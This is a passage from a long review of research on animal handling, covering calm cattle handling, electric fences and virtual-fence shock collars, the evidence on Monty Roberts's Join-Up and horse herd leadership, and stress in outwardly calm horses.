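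All five differences were statistically significant, and cortisol fell by about a third. But the ranches changed the handling and the yard together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Two of the ranches showed no improvement in how the cattle left the chute. Another Brazilian experiment changed only the handling. On the same five-point scale, the 66 cows handled calmly averaged 1.62 in the chute, compared with 2.12 for the 60 handled aggressively.

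Training can also protect the carcass. Mota-Rojas and colleagues cite a programme that cut the share of cattle with bruises from 20 percent to 1.3 percent. Stress before slaughter uses up energy stored in the muscles, which can leave the meat dark, firm and dry. In one group of zebu crosses, 25 percent of the excitable animals had dark meat, compared with 7 percent of the calm ones. But this comparison is of temperament, and calm animals might produce better meat regardless of how people treat them. Jones cites more direct evidence that handling affects meat, from research in which electric prods made beef tougher.

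Dairy cows produce less milk for people they fear. In an experiment with 14 Holsteins, the presence of a handler who had treated them roughly increased the milk left in the udder by 70 percent and reduced the yield by 0.72 kilograms. In a survey of 66 Australian farms, yields were also lower where workers hit or pushed the cows more often (a correlation of −0.36). The survey alone can't show that rough handling lowered the yields, since difficult cows may provoke it, but the experiment suggests that fear causes at least part of the loss.

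Despite these gains, good handling is not universal. Grandin has noted that ranchers and plants adopted her facility designs faster than the handling methods that go with them. A manager can buy a curved race, but good handling requires continued supervision. Grandin has also seen serious abuse in well-designed plants.

### Where the method fails

The method only works if the animal has room to move away. If the flight zone is larger than the pen, the animal can't get far enough away, and it may run over the person while trying. Cattle in a race may rear for the same reason when someone leans over them. Pushing a rearing animal back down makes matters worse, but it usually settles if the person leaves. In tests for *Validating the use of pen scores to capture behaviors expressed by cattle*, a person entered the pen with each heifer. Some heifers ran wildly around the pen, and the scoring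 system had a category for those the person judged too dangerous to approach.

Isolation has a similar effect. A steer that is calm among its companions may charge when a handler separates it from them, and many serious accidents involve a lone animal. Putting other cattle in with it usually works better than applying more pressure.

A cow with a calf may stand her ground or attack, because protecting the calf matters more to her than keeping her distance. No good experiment has measured how often cows do this to people, but *Insights from Koala–Cattle Interaction Experiments* gives some idea of the effect of having a calf. Cows with calves had an 81 percent chance of making a threat display in a test, compared with 4 percent for cows that were not producing milk.

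At the other extreme, very tame cattle, such as those reared by hand, may not move at all. Grandin found that pigs she had petted every week also tended to be harder to drive, because they came up to be petted. People have to lead such animals with a halter or a bucket of feed. Grandin recommends teaching cattle that usually follow people to accept driving as well, so they don't panic when strangers drive them at an auction or a slaughter plant.

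### Who benefits from easy movement

Much of this work helps people move cattle to slaughter, and critics object that it serves the handler more than the animal. Grandin's early paper on meat plants partly supports this objection by recommending the designs as a way to save labour and reduce losses from bruising. *The Animal Ethics of Temple Grandin* assesses her work from the standpoint of animal protection. On that view, an animal's interest in avoiding suffering counts as much as a similar human interest, and killing animals for food is hard to justify where nutritious plant foods are widely available. Moving cattle calmly to the stunner doesn't answer the objection to killing them, and may make slaughter easier for consumers to accept.

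In *Response to "Healthy Conversation About Meat?"* (2023), Grandin replies to critics of another article. She distinguishes the view that using animals for food is wrong from the view that people can do it ethically, and she bases her work on the second. She says she never claimed that cattle at slaughter were free of stress, only that their stress was similar to that of handling on a ranch. Mota-Rojas and colleagues, who include Grandin, likewise report that cows can release as much cortisol when handled for vaccination as when they go to slaughter.

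That is a good answer to the claim that cattle are terrified because they know they are about to die. It is less reassuring about their welfare, because handling on a ranch can also be very stressful. Calm handling benefits an animal that people are going to move anyway, but the animal's willingness to walk into a slaughter plant is not evidence that it would accept what happens there.

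## Electric fences and virtual-fence collars

Using the flight zone to move cattle requires a person to be present. The rest of the time, a fence keeps them in, often a thin wire that any adult cow could walk through. Farmers have used electric fences since the 1930s. Some now replace the wire with a collar that makes a sound and then gives a shock.

### Why a thin wire holds cattle

An energiser sends a brief high-voltage pulse along the wire about once a second. An animal that touches the wire completes the circuit to the ground and feels a shock. It learns to associate the sight of the wire with the shock and keeps away. In Alberta Farmer Express's *Don't be spooked by electric fences*, the beef specialist Andrea Hanson calls the fence a psychological barrier and says that some producers have steered trained cattle with plain twine. Thomas (2025), in *Electric Fence Works Best for Fenceline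 Weaning*, describes a rancher who chased a heifer the length of a paddock to rope her. The heifer stopped dead at an electrified string but crashed through barbed wire.

Martiskainen, Tuomisto and colleagues (2008), in *Training dairy bull calves to stay within light-built electric fences*, measured how quickly cattle learn to avoid an electric fence. They let 19 calves, about 11 weeks old, into a yard with an electric fence 70 centimetres inside a wooden one. The wooden fence was there because an untrained animal may go straight through the wire. The calves received the most shocks in the first hour, and far fewer on the second day than on the first. They didn't stop touching the electric fence altogether, perhaps because the bare yard gave them little else to do.

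Two steel wires on posts weighing 163 grams each then held the calves at pasture for four months. The only breakout happened when two calves in the first group ran through a fence between paddocks as the group galloped about after being let out. The researchers added a white tape to make the fence easier to see, and no calf in the next group tried to break through.

Near the end of that summer, the researchers switched the current off for a few days, and none of the calves escaped. An animal that never touches the wire can't discover that the current is off. The following year, nine of the calves, now bulls, each received one or two shocks in a one-hour refresher session and then avoided the fence. *Pre-Exposure to an Electrical Stimulus Primes Associative Pairing* reports that heifers touched an electric tape 105 times in six days, but only once in a second period eight weeks later.

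Not all cattle that learn to avoid an electric fence do so indefinitely. During a power failure in their second summer, a few of the Finnish bulls broke the fence and got out. In 2008 Martiskainen and colleagues knew of no study of how quickly cattle stop avoiding a fence once the shocks stop, which would indicate how long a farmer has to repair a dead one. *Training cattle and sheep to an electric fence*, a guide from the British farming body AHDB, recommends checking the fence regularly because cattle regularly test it.

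### How the collar works

The farmer draws a boundary on a phone or computer, and the system sends the coordinates to each animal's collar. The collar uses satellite signals to calculate the animal's position, direction and speed. In the eShepherd system, made by the New Zealand company Gallagher, an animal that reaches the boundary hears a rising tone for two and a half seconds. If it turns away, nothing else happens. If it keeps going, the collar shocks its neck with an 800-volt pulse that lasts less than a second.

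The collar repeats the tone and pulse up to three times. It then stops, records the animal as escaped and alerts the farmer. The animal can walk back in without triggering a tone or pulse, whereas cattle that have broken out through a wire have to get past it again to return.

A virtual-fence collar's tone warns the animal that a firmer signal may follow, as a rider's light touch does. The pulse punishes walking forward, and turning back is negatively reinforced because it ends the tone. Unlike a handler who loses their temper, the collar applies the same rule every time.

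The rule needs some refining because a grazing cow takes a few steps, stops and takes a few more, which resembles the correct response to the tone. An earlier eShepherd collar therefore gave a pulse after three tones in a row if the animal was still creeping forward, according to *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing for Cattle Behavior* (Campbell, Lea and colleagues, 2019).

### How many shocks it takes

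Campbell's team kept 32 Angus steers behind virtual fences for about four weeks and another 32 behind electric tape, in groups of eight. On average, a steer needed 2.5 pairings of tone and pulse before it first responded to the tone alone, and none needed more than six. Cattle learned more slowly in earlier work cited by Lee and colleagues (2018) in *A Framework to Assess the Impact of New Animal Management Technologies*, where half had learned after about six encounters.

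But one correct response may be luck. In *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in a 12-day trial with 171 beef cattle in eastern Germany. They counted the pulses each animal received before the first day on which at least 80 percent of its tones passed without a pulse. Young and adult cattle needed about eight, and those aged 13 to 24 months about eleven, though the difference was not significant. Only 102 of the 171 reached this standard, partly because many rarely went near the boundary.

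In both trials the cattle increasingly responded to the tone alone. In the German trial, the share of tones not followed by a pulse rose from 50 percent on the first day to 83 percent on the last. In Campbell's four groups, it rose from 49 to 74 percent in the first week to 76 to 89 percent in the third, then fell to 65 to 80 percent in the fourth, when grass was short and the steers may have had more reason to try to cross the virtual fence.

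Cattle cross the line mostly while they are learning. In the German herd, 18 animals crossed on the second day, 18 on the third, one on the fourth and none after that. Campbell's steers spent less than 3 percent of their time on the wrong side, and the dairy cows in Lomax, Colusso and Clark's *Does Virtual Fencing Work for Grazing Dairy Cattle?* (2019) spent under 1 percent over six days. Nason's *Virtual fencing delivers 99pc sheep, 96pc cattle compliance in US grazing trial* (2026) reports 96 percent compliance among cattle in a year-long trial. That is enough for managing grazing but not for keeping cattle off a neighbouring railway.

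Pinto and colleagues found no relationship between the number of pulses cattle received in the first two days and how quickly they improved afterwards (r² = 0.001, so early pulses explained 0.1% of the variation). They had expected cattle that received more pulses early on to improve faster.

### Cattle that follow the others

Some animals received far more tones and pulses than others. In the German herd, one received 101 tones and 11 pulses over the 12 days, while four received neither. Differences between individuals accounted for 39 percent of the variation in daily success. The UK Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the welfare implications of using virtual fencing systems* (2022) describes herds in which two or three animals get 30 to 50 percent of the day's tones. These may be bold animals that graze right up to the limit, slow learners, or low-ranking animals that get tones and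 sometimes shocks because others push them into the boundary.

Some cattle probably stay in because the rest of the herd does. Campbell's team saw steers turn away at the tone before they had ever felt a pulse, so it left these responses out of the learning figures. The Animal Welfare Committee cites a small experiment with sheep in which the flock stayed together when two thirds wore collars, but when only a third did, the sheep without collars walked out.

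None of this shows how many cattle in a working herd know what the tone means. An animal that receives few shocks may have learned quickly, copied its neighbours or grazed elsewhere, and its collar data would look much the same in each case. Testing animals one at a time would separate these possibilities. The difference matters to the farmer because cattle that follow others can also follow them over the line, and Pinto and colleagues cite a case in which cattle followed a leader across.

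### Stress and welfare

Campbell's trial found little difference in stress between the two kinds of fence. Levels of cortisol breakdown products in the dung did not differ significantly overall and fell over time in both groups. The steers with virtual fences lay down for about 16 minutes less a day. In the first half of the trial they gained 32 kilograms, compared with 49 for those behind tape, but the difference did not recur in the second half. Campbell's team worked for CSIRO, the Australian research agency that developed and licensed the technology, so independent results are especially valuable. Pinto and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that found no sign of harm to cattle welfare.

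Moving boundaries are harder on the animals. The Animal Welfare Committee describes an experiment in which dairy cows behind a virtual fence that moved across the pasture grazed less and had more cortisol in their milk than cows behind electric fencing. However, the experiment was short, and the cows may still have been learning. A boundary that closes in from behind is worse still, because cattle have learned to turn round at the tone, which takes them into the boundary. The committee reports that they are likely to turn repeatedly, and wants farmers to move a rear boundary forward only after the animals have left the area.

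Some animals don't learn what the tone means, and average results can obscure this. A steer that understands the tone can avoid every shock, but one that doesn't can neither predict nor prevent the shocks, and these are the conditions that produce learned helplessness. The committee recommends moving such animals to an ordinary fence. Grumett and Butterworth, in *Electric shock control of farmed animals*, set a stricter condition for any use of shocks: they must bring clear welfare benefits that farmers can't practicably achieve in another way.

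### Law and spread

Sweden banned virtual fencing in 2018 because of its possible long-term effects on welfare, then legalised it for cattle and sheep from January 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that Denmark planned to legalise it for cattle, and that Norway, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were among the countries that already allowed it. Germany and Switzerland still prohibited the collars when Irish Farmers Journal published *Virtual fencing on the rise in Europe*. Wales allows shock collars on cattle, although it bans them on dogs.

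Virtual-fence collars are now legal in all six of Australia's dairying states, according to *Virtual fencing and herding option now available to all dairy farmers* (Hancock, 2026). *First virtual fencing system approved for use in South Australia*, by the state's primary industries department (PIRSA), explains that South Australia permits them only for cattle and approves each system separately. In *Virtual Fencing*, the animal charity RSPCA NSW had asked for mandatory codes of practice before any change to New South Wales law, and for a review within 12 to 18 months.

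In 2022 the Animal Welfare Committee knew of just over 140 users of virtual fencing in the United Kingdom. By 2025, 23 percent of Tasmania's dairy cows and more than 200,000 cattle in New Zealand were under virtual fencing, according to Country News's *Virtual fencing legalised in NSW*. The Norwegian manufacturer Nofence puts its total at more than 200,000 collars, but it also makes them for sheep and goats, according to AgNavigator's *Nofence pushes back on welfare concerns as it tops 200,000 collars* (2026). In September 2026 the US Bureau of Land Management, which leases public land to ranchers, formed a partnership with the collar company Halter, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Halter, BLM partner on virtual fencing* (2026).

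### Where the collar fails

The collar can only make crossing unpleasant, so it fails when an animal wants something on the other side badly enough. On the sixth day of the German trial, someone accidentally put feed near the boundary. More cattle approached the boundary, and the share of warning tones not followed by a pulse dropped to 56 percent. Some farmers leave calves without collars so they can graze ahead of their mothers. Most cows seem to accept this, but a few become distressed and walk through the shock to reach their calves.

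Animals also escape when frightened. Users told the Animal Welfare Committee that most escapes followed something unusual, such as dogs, thunder, low-flying aircraft or a strange vehicle. The collar that Campbell tested gave no tone or pulse to an animal moving above a certain speed, so it would not have stopped a bolting steer. That may be sensible, since a shock could frighten the animal further. The committee advises against relying on virtual fences near main roads, railways or steep drops, and recommends a second kind of fence wherever there are bulls.

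Virtual fences can also fail for technical reasons. In winter, especially in the north or under trees, a collar's battery may last only four to six weeks, and someone has to gather and restrain the animal to change it. A flat battery is a more serious problem than a dead electric wire, because cattle can still see the wire, whereas a dead collar gives no tone to stop them from crossing the boundary. *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?* (2017), an earlier trial by Campbell's group, found that heifers moved onto newly opened ground within about four hours of a boundary shifting. They had learned to respond to the tone rather than to avoid a particular place, so the fence can be moved, but it also stops working soon after the tone does.

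Losing the mobile phone signal has a less immediate effect. The collar still enforces the last boundary it received, but the farmer can't see where the animals are and usually can't move the boundary. If cattle need to reach higher ground in a flood, the boundary may keep them in danger.

Users report that errors in satellite positioning make boundaries drift by a couple of metres or more, so a cow standing still may hear the tone and then feel the pulse. Pinto's team measured an average error of about one metre for its collars, but cites tests of other systems in which the error was roughly 7 to 11 metres during movement. The committee therefore advises keeping boundaries away from water and shade.

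### Control with no handler present

A person moving cattle can step back when a cow hesitates. The collar responds only to position, direction and speed, so it responds the same way whether a cow is looking for her calf or for better grass. The farmer chooses the boundary, but engineers who never meet the cow set the rule for when the collar shocks her.

Very few people know the whole rule that a collar follows. Campbell's paper withholds the strength of the pulse, the speed limits and the number of pulses after which the collar shuts off, as "commercial in confidence". In 2022 the Animal Welfare Committee could find only one manufacturer that published its settings, which for cattle were a pulse of 0.2 joules lasting one second. Halter's collars typically deliver 0.1 joules, but a small proportion of animals need up to 0.45, according to the University of Tasmania's *Behavioural response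 of dairy cows to different shock energies*. The committee wants manufacturers to publish their settings, partly so that governments can set limits.

A farmer can use the system without this knowledge, but from a distance sees the animals only as dots on a map and can't feel them resist, as a rider using a curb bit can. Someone still has to train the herd inside a physical fence, walk the boundary to check it, and inspect the animals. The committee fears that the collars will attract landowners who know too little about livestock to do this well, and it asks every user to have a backup way to contain the animals.

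## The round pen and the idea of the human as herd leader

Monty Roberts, a Californian horse trainer who died in August 2026 at 91, thought that a trainer's control over a horse came from their relationship. He said that at 13 he had watched wild horses in Nevada and recognised a silent body language, which he later named Equus. He used it in a method called Join-Up, which he demonstrated to Queen Elizabeth II's stable staff in 1989. His first book sold more than five million copies. Join-Up became the best-known technique of natural horsemanship, a movement whose trainers say they work with the horse's own social behaviour.

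If Roberts was right, a horse obeys a person for much the same reason that it gives way to another horse. People would then control horses less through tools or discomfort than through a role that horses already recognise.

### How Join-Up works

The trainer turns the horse loose in a round pen, a circular enclosure with a fence too high to jump, and drives it away by facing it squarely, staring at it and waving an arm or throwing a rope towards it. The horse canters along the fence. After a while it turns its inside ear towards the trainer and makes smaller circles, and it may lick, chew and lower its head. The trainer then stops, looks down and turns away. The horse slows, halts and usually walks up to the trainer, who rubs its forehead and walks off. If all goes well, the horse follows without a rope.

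Trainers who use the method say they are imitating a lead mare, who drives a misbehaving youngster out of the herd until it shows it is ready to behave. In their view, the chewing and lowered head are signs of submission, and the horse follows because it has accepted the trainer as its leader.

Learning theory offers a simpler explanation. Being chased is aversive, and the chasing stops when the horse turns towards the trainer, so the horse turns sooner next time. Even a frightened horse can learn to approach the person who frightened it, because the fence stops it from getting further away and the trainer can ease off in stages, first when it slows, then when it looks inwards, and then when it steps closer. Eventually the horse learns that staying beside the trainer is the only way to avoid being chased.

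The two explanations predict different behavior. A horse that has accepted a leader should stay with that person in other places and be slower to follow a stranger. A horse that has learned how to stop a chase should follow anyone in the pen, but has no reason to follow outside it.

### Testing why the horse follows

Krueger (2007), in *Behaviour of Horses in the "Round Pen Technique"*, tested 26 riding horses in a 20-metre square inside their usual arena. On the first day, four followed the trainer immediately and 19 followed after a chase. Krueger stopped the session for the other three after 30 minutes because they were sweating heavily and had stopped responding. They may have shut down under pressure. All three followed in later sessions. A week after the first session, 15 of the 26 followed without a chase.

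Ten of the horses then had seven more sessions, three of them with new trainers. In the other four, the original trainer worked silently, then without a rope, then without pushing or grooming the horse, and finally with a sheet over her own head and body. The horses generally followed much sooner than on the first day, and in the last two sessions all ten followed immediately.

After three of these sessions, Krueger led each horse into a large pasture where its companions were grazing and let it go. The first time, eight of the ten walked away immediately and the other two stayed for 15 and 20 seconds. On the later occasions, about half stayed, but none for more than three minutes.

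These results fit the learning explanation much better than the leadership one. The pasture was a hard test because it had grass and other horses, but horses are supposed to stay with a herd leader even when there is grass to eat. A more serious weakness is that no horses spent the same time in the arena with a trainer who never chased them, so some might have started to follow without being chased. Krueger thought the horses might simply have learned how to avoid a chase, but left open whether dominance played a part in the first few sessions.

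Cath Henshall, Barbara Padalino and Paul McGreevy replaced the trainer with a remote-controlled car. The University of Sydney's *Researchers urge rethink of 'Monty Roberts' horse training method* (2012) describes how they chased horses with the car and stopped it whenever a horse halted and turned to face it. The car stayed still as long as the horse kept facing it, and some horses learned to walk up and touch it. The car had no ears, eyes or shoulders, so the horses can't have been responding to a close imitation of a mare.

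Henshall called the horses' responses to the car "similar, though not identical" to those in ordinary round-pen training. *A Review of the Round Pen Technique for Training Horses* goes further, saying that the car produced the same responses as a trainer. Henshall's more cautious wording allows that a person's posture may have some additional effect. Henshall also disputes the claim that Join-Up gives the horse a free choice, since the horse is chased again if it doesn't stay with the trainer.

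Ordinary users of the method get mixed results. *An analysis of equine round pen training videos posted online* (Kydd, Padalino and colleagues, 2017) covered 45 videos, 24 by amateurs and 21 by professionals. The average session lasted just over four minutes, and the trainer spent more than half of that time chasing the horse. Horses that were chased more were no more likely to follow the trainer (p = 0.557). This fits learning theory, which holds that a horse learns from the moment the pressure stops. However, the evidence is limited because people edit their videos and the study excluded sessions longer than 400 seconds.

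The professionals' horses kicked, bucked, tried to escape or showed other signs of conflict 1.6 times per session on average, compared with 3.0 for the amateurs' horses. The professionals also spent more time watching their horses, which probably helped them stop chasing at the right moment. According to the paper's abstract, the professionals waved their arms significantly less, but the difference is not significant in the results section (p = 0.204).

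### Whether the signals mean what trainers think

Licking and chewing may have little to do with submission. In the videos, the amateurs' horses licked, chewed or lowered their heads 3.3 times per session, and the professionals' horses only 0.9 times. If these are signs of submission, the horses submitted more to the less skilled trainers. But the professionals may have stopped chasing at the first sign, as Kydd and colleagues suggest. Stress may also make horses lick and chew by drying their mouths. Horses also do this while people pull hairs out of their manes, which is probably painful.

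Warren-Smith and McGreevy (2008), in *Preliminary investigations into the ethological relevance of round-pen (round-yard) training of horses*, put each of six mares in a round pen with a young horse for eight minutes. The mares chased the young horses for about three and a half seconds of that time (0.73 percent). The young horses licked, chewed and lowered their heads mostly while facing away from the mare, which makes it less likely that they were signalling to her. They also spent less time close to her as the test went on. However, the mares and young horses were strangers, so the test doesn't show how a mare treats young horses in her own herd.

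Roberts also taught that a direct stare drives a horse away and that looking down invites it back. But in a test with 104 horses and ponies at pasture, eye contact made no difference to whether a handler could catch them. In another test, 12 semi-feral ponies were more likely to flee when the handler looked away. Kydd and colleagues conclude that horses learn the meaning of a trainer's gaze from what follows it.

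Join-Up could still be a good way to train a horse, even if Roberts was wrong about why it works. Fowler, Kennedy and Marlin (2012), in *A Comparison of the Monty Roberts Technique*, matched 14 untrained horses for temperament and randomly assigned them to Roberts's method or a conventional British one. Each trainer had up to 30 minutes a day with each horse for 20 days. Roberts's method led to lower heart rates at first saddling and first ride, and so did similar methods in a separate study of young Arabian horses. But only two trainers took part in Fowler's trial, so one may just have been better than the other. Both methods also involved much more than the first chase, which makes it hard to say what the chase contributed.

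### Who leads a herd of horses

The idea of a lead mare combines dominance, in which one animal regularly gives way to another, with leadership, which means starting or directing the group's movements, although an animal can have one without the other.

*Is Leadership a Reliable Concept in Animals?* (Bourjade, Thierry and colleagues, 2015) looked for leaders in two families of Przewalski's horses, one of 12 and one of six, in a 380-hectare enclosure in France. Over about 200 hours, the researchers recorded 85 movements between feeding places or to shelter. They tested three definitions of a leader: the horse that leaves first, the horse that walks in front, and the horse that others join fastest.

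No horse met all three criteria. In the larger family, the third-ranked mare, a 15-year-old, left first in 39 percent of the movements that a single horse started. The fifth-ranked mare, a five-year-old, left first in 29 percent and was the horse most often in front. In the smaller family, no horse left first significantly more often than chance would predict. In both families, the others did not join any one horse faster than another. Before a movement, about three horses typically showed signs of getting ready to leave, and in 22 of the 85 movements two or three set off together.

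Bourjade and colleagues reasonably conclude that several horses shared the decision to move, but that doesn't mean all had equal influence. If each of the 12 horses had been equally likely to leave first, each would have done so about 8 percent of the time. The 15-year-old mare left first nearly five times as often as that. Whether she counts as a leader depends on how much influence the word requires. The study covered only two families and left out flights from danger.

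*Observations on Anti-Predator Defense Behavior in Feral Horses in Venezuela* reports that fast two- and three-year-olds usually ran at the front of a stampede, but that no horse kept the lead. When riders drove a mixed herd of horses and cattle towards some pens, the experienced horses in the middle swerved away first. The young ones in front changed direction only after that, so a person who saw only the front of the herd would have picked the wrong leaders.

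Other evidence is more favourable to the traditional view. Hartmann, Christensen and McGreevy (2017), in *Dominance and Leadership*, cite two studies in which other horses followed high-ranking animals more often than low-ranking ones, and one that found no such effect. Stallions also sometimes herd their mares together, especially when a rival approaches. So rank may matter in some groups and situations, but little evidence suggests that a single mare directs everything.

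### Rank between horses, and between horses and people

Horses have dominance relationships, and people who know the horses can recognise them. For *Are Users Good Assessors of Social Dominance in Domestic Horses?* (2024), Jastrzębska, Siemieniuch and colleagues asked eight people at a Polish riding school to rank its 20 horses from most to least dominant. The researchers also tested all 190 possible pairs of horses, putting each pair together for five minutes with a small pile of hay.

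The raters agreed fairly well, at 0.65 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four of them had helped with the hay tests, and their agreement was 0.97. Agreement among the other four was only 0.57, which better reflects what people know from everyday contact. Horses that the raters ranked low generally ate for less time and backed away more when threatened. But one horse kept the other from eating in only 24 of the 190 tests. Riding instructors can use their knowledge of the horses' ranks to decide which horse should follow which on a ride.

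None of this shows that horses include people in their rankings. In 2017, the International Society for Equitation Science (ISES), which promotes research on horse training, issued a position statement advising trainers not to base their work on dominance or leadership. ISES argues that each horse learns which others it can displace and which it should avoid, and probably has no idea of a ranking that covers the whole herd. If so, a horse can't want to take the top position from its rider.

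Hartmann and colleagues add that horses show rank mainly when competing for food and other limited resources, which are usually absent in training. They also note that when a rider falls off, the horse usually goes back to its companions instead of staying with its supposed leader. In *The horse-human dyad*, McGreevy, Oddie and colleagues (2009) accept that some interactions between people and horses resemble those between horses, but argue that no single comparison fits them all, especially riding. Pony Club Australia's *Misapplied Behaviour* makes the same point about riding, noting that horses very rarely climb on each other's backs except to mate.

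These arguments don't rule out dominance in the narrow sense. If a horse regularly steps back when its owner walks towards it, the owner is dominant by the usual definition. But this only describes the horse's behaviour, without explaining how it came about or showing that the horse will obey the owner in anything else.

### Whether horses see people as predators

Another popular theory is that horses see people as predators. In *Nay to Prey*, Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Steklis (2025) object to explaining horses' behaviour by calling them a prey species. Trainers often say that predators such as people have forward-facing eyes and that prey have eyes on the sides of their heads. The researchers compared 194 mammal species and, after allowing for how closely the species were related, found no significant link between diet and the direction of the eye sockets. They also cite an experiment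 in which the smell of wolves and lions made horses more watchful but did not raise their heart rates unless there was also a sudden noise.

Steklis and colleagues propose that thousands of years of living with people have made horses good at cooperating with them. For example, horses can tell whether a person is paying attention and can recognise people from photographs. But these abilities could have come from living in herds, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are weak evidence for the proposal.

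The researchers object to the assumption that horses are born afraid of people. They don't deny that horses have defences against predators such as wolves and pumas, which still eat feral horses. In one study the researchers cite, semi-feral foals born in a forest stayed further from people than foals of the same breed born in a stable. This suggests that experience matters a great deal, which is a problem for any theory that horses automatically treat people as predators or as other horses.

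### Bell mares and lead steers

People do use the tendency of animals to follow each other. In the American West, packers put a bell on a mare and let a string of mules follow her. At night they could tie up or hobble the mare, and the mules stayed nearby. The Texas rancher Charles Goodnight used a belled steer called Old Blue to lead herds to the railway at Dodge City. In Spain, herders use trained oxen to lead fighting bulls through the streets and out of the ring.

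The lead animal doesn't have to be dominant for this to work. A fighting bull will often go with a castrated ox, even though the ox is unlikely to outrank it. In an experiment described by Hartmann and colleagues, researchers trained one sheep in a flock to walk to a panel when it heard a sound. The rest of the flock tended to follow, although the trained sheep didn't look back, call or herd them. In another experiment, horses that knew the location of food walked towards it more steadily than the others, and the horses that attracted followers took more direct routes. An animal may be able to lead others just by setting off as if it knows where it is going.

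Age or experience can make an animal more influential. Christensen trained one horse in each of several groups of four to tolerate an opening umbrella, then opened the umbrella in front of the whole group. When all four were two-year-olds, the three frightened horses made the trained one run too. When the trained horse was over five, the younger ones were less afraid. Rank may also add influence in cattle, since Šárová and colleagues found in 2010 that dominant cows had more effect on where a beef herd went.

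Bell mares therefore show that people can exploit animals' social behaviour without taking part in it. The packer doesn't need the mules to accept him as their leader, because they follow the mare and he can tie her up.

### The Fulani and their cattle

The best case for people as herd members comes from West Africa. In the 1970s, the American researchers Dale Lott and Benjamin Hart studied Fulani herders in Nigeria, who managed cattle on foot, without fences and with little equipment beyond a stick. A herder threatened by a bull would shout, charge at it and hit it, and boys learned to do the same. Herders also walked ahead of the cattle, calling them to follow, and stroked them where cattle lick each other. Lott and Hart argued that the herders controlled the cattle by entering their social system, partly as dominant animals.

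Some of a herder's control over cattle has little to do with dominance. Cattle have good reason to follow a person who regularly leads them to grass and water. Stroking reduces their fear of people, as Lürzel's experiments with heifers showed. Many Fulani also tie up the calves at camp in the evening, which gives the cows a reason to come back.

A herder's charge at a bull is harder to separate from dominance. Herders hit a bull that threatens them but not one that backs away, so learning theory predicts that the bull will back away sooner next time. But a bull learns to give way to a stronger bull in much the same way. Dominance between cattle is partly learned, and Lott and Hart were right that the herder ends up in a position similar to the dominant animal's.

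The remaining disagreement is about whether the bull sees the herder as a kind of bull. If it does, a new herder should have to establish himself with each bull separately, as a new bull would, whereas a bull that has learned what people with sticks do should give way to most of them from the start. Lott and Hart's observations can't settle this, and there seems to be no experiment that does. Krueger's horses followed new trainers almost as quickly as the original one, which suggests that animals can generalise from one person to another.

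There is better evidence that Price and Wallach's isolated, hand-reared bulls treated people as members of their own species, but this made the bulls more dangerous. If a bull sees a person as a rival, that person may have to fight for a rank they would not otherwise need.

### Punishment in the name of respect

Often it makes no difference which theory a trainer believes. A trainer who wants to be a calm leader and one who wants to apply negative reinforcement may both ask a horse to step back and reward it by relaxing when it does.

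The theories lead to different decisions when the horse does something unwelcome. A trainer who thinks in terms of dominance may see biting or rearing as a challenge and punish the horse to win respect. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a horse that threatens people at feeding time. The person puts down the feed and leaves, so the horse may have learned that threats bring food or make people go away. Hitting the horse could make it more aggressive, whereas giving a group of horses constant access to hay removes much of their reason to compete. A horse may also bite or buck because it is in pain, and a trainer who blames disrespect may not think to call a vet.

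The same mistake can spoil a session in the round pen. According to *A Review of the Round Pen Technique for Training Horses*, some trainers consider a horse disrespectful if it stops but doesn't walk up to them, so they chase it again. The horse then learns that stopping doesn't end the chase. It may become more frightened, and ISES points out that horses usually keep away from an aggressive opponent. Fenner, McLean and McGreevy (2019) warn in *Cutting to the chase* that other training that involves chasing, such as fast work on a long rein, can carry similar risks.

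Belief in dominance doesn't have to lead to harsh treatment. Roberts spent decades campaigning against violence towards horses, and a trainer who understands reinforcement can still hit a horse. Hartmann et al. and ISES say this belief encourages punishment, which is plausible, but neither cites a study comparing how often trainers with different beliefs punish their horses.

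## Calm horses that are under stress

Monty Roberts took a lowered head and chewing as signs that a horse had accepted him. Most handlers rely on a simpler sign and assume that a horse standing still is calm. They are often right, since a frightened horse usually tries to leave. But a horse that has been tied up, held or trained to stand may keep still however it feels.

### Standing still for the clippers

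Owners often clip the thick winter coats of horses that work hard. Clipping shouldn't hurt, but the clippers buzz and vibrate against the skin for 45 minutes or more, and some horses resist every time.

*An assessment of the aversive nature of an animal management procedure* (Yarnell, Hall and Billett, 2013) compared five riding horses that normally stood quietly for clipping with five that regularly resisted. The yard manager at Nottingham Trent University chose the horses. An experienced operator held running clippers without blades against each horse's neck, sides and front legs for ten minutes, without speaking to or rewarding it. Twenty students scored videos of the horses from 1 (very relaxed) to 5 (very restless). The compliant horses' average score rose from 1.7 before the procedure to 1.9 during it, while the resisting horses' average rose from 2.7 to 3.5.

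Cortisol rose in both groups despite their different behaviour. It peaked 20 minutes after the clippers started, having risen from 2.7 to 6.3 nanograms per millilitre of saliva in the compliant horses and from 2.7 to 4.3 in the resisting ones. The researchers also measured eye temperature, which tends to rise with stress, using a thermal camera, and it rose by a similar amount in both groups. The resisting horses had higher heart rates, but the difference was significant only at the end of the ten minutes, and their restlessness could explain it.

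In The Horse's *Is Clipping Still Stressful for Well-Behaved Horses?*, Carol Hall, one of the researchers, attributes the horses' calm to training. People have rewarded them for accepting things quietly, and that habit tends to override their wish to escape.

The trial was small, though. With only five horses in each group, the researchers could have detected only a large difference between them. Cortisol also varied so much among the compliant horses that one or two may account for most of the rise, which was not statistically significant in that group alone. The researchers also didn't test the horses in the barn without clippers. The horses' eyes warmed by about 3.6°C, but nearly half of that warming came before the clippers touched them, so being tied up in the barn may have caused some of the stress. Still, apart from their lower heart rates, the compliant horses showed no physical sign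 of being less stressed than the others.

### Tarpaulins and streamers

In *Poker Face*, Squibb, Griffin and colleagues (2018) tested 46 privately owned horses at Hartpury, an English college. A handler led each horse over a blue tarpaulin and, in a separate test, under a pole hung with two-metre plastic streamers. The handler used only pressure on the lead rope and gave up if the horse had not crossed within three minutes. Nearly all the horses crossed the tarpaulin, but only 62 percent went through the streamers.

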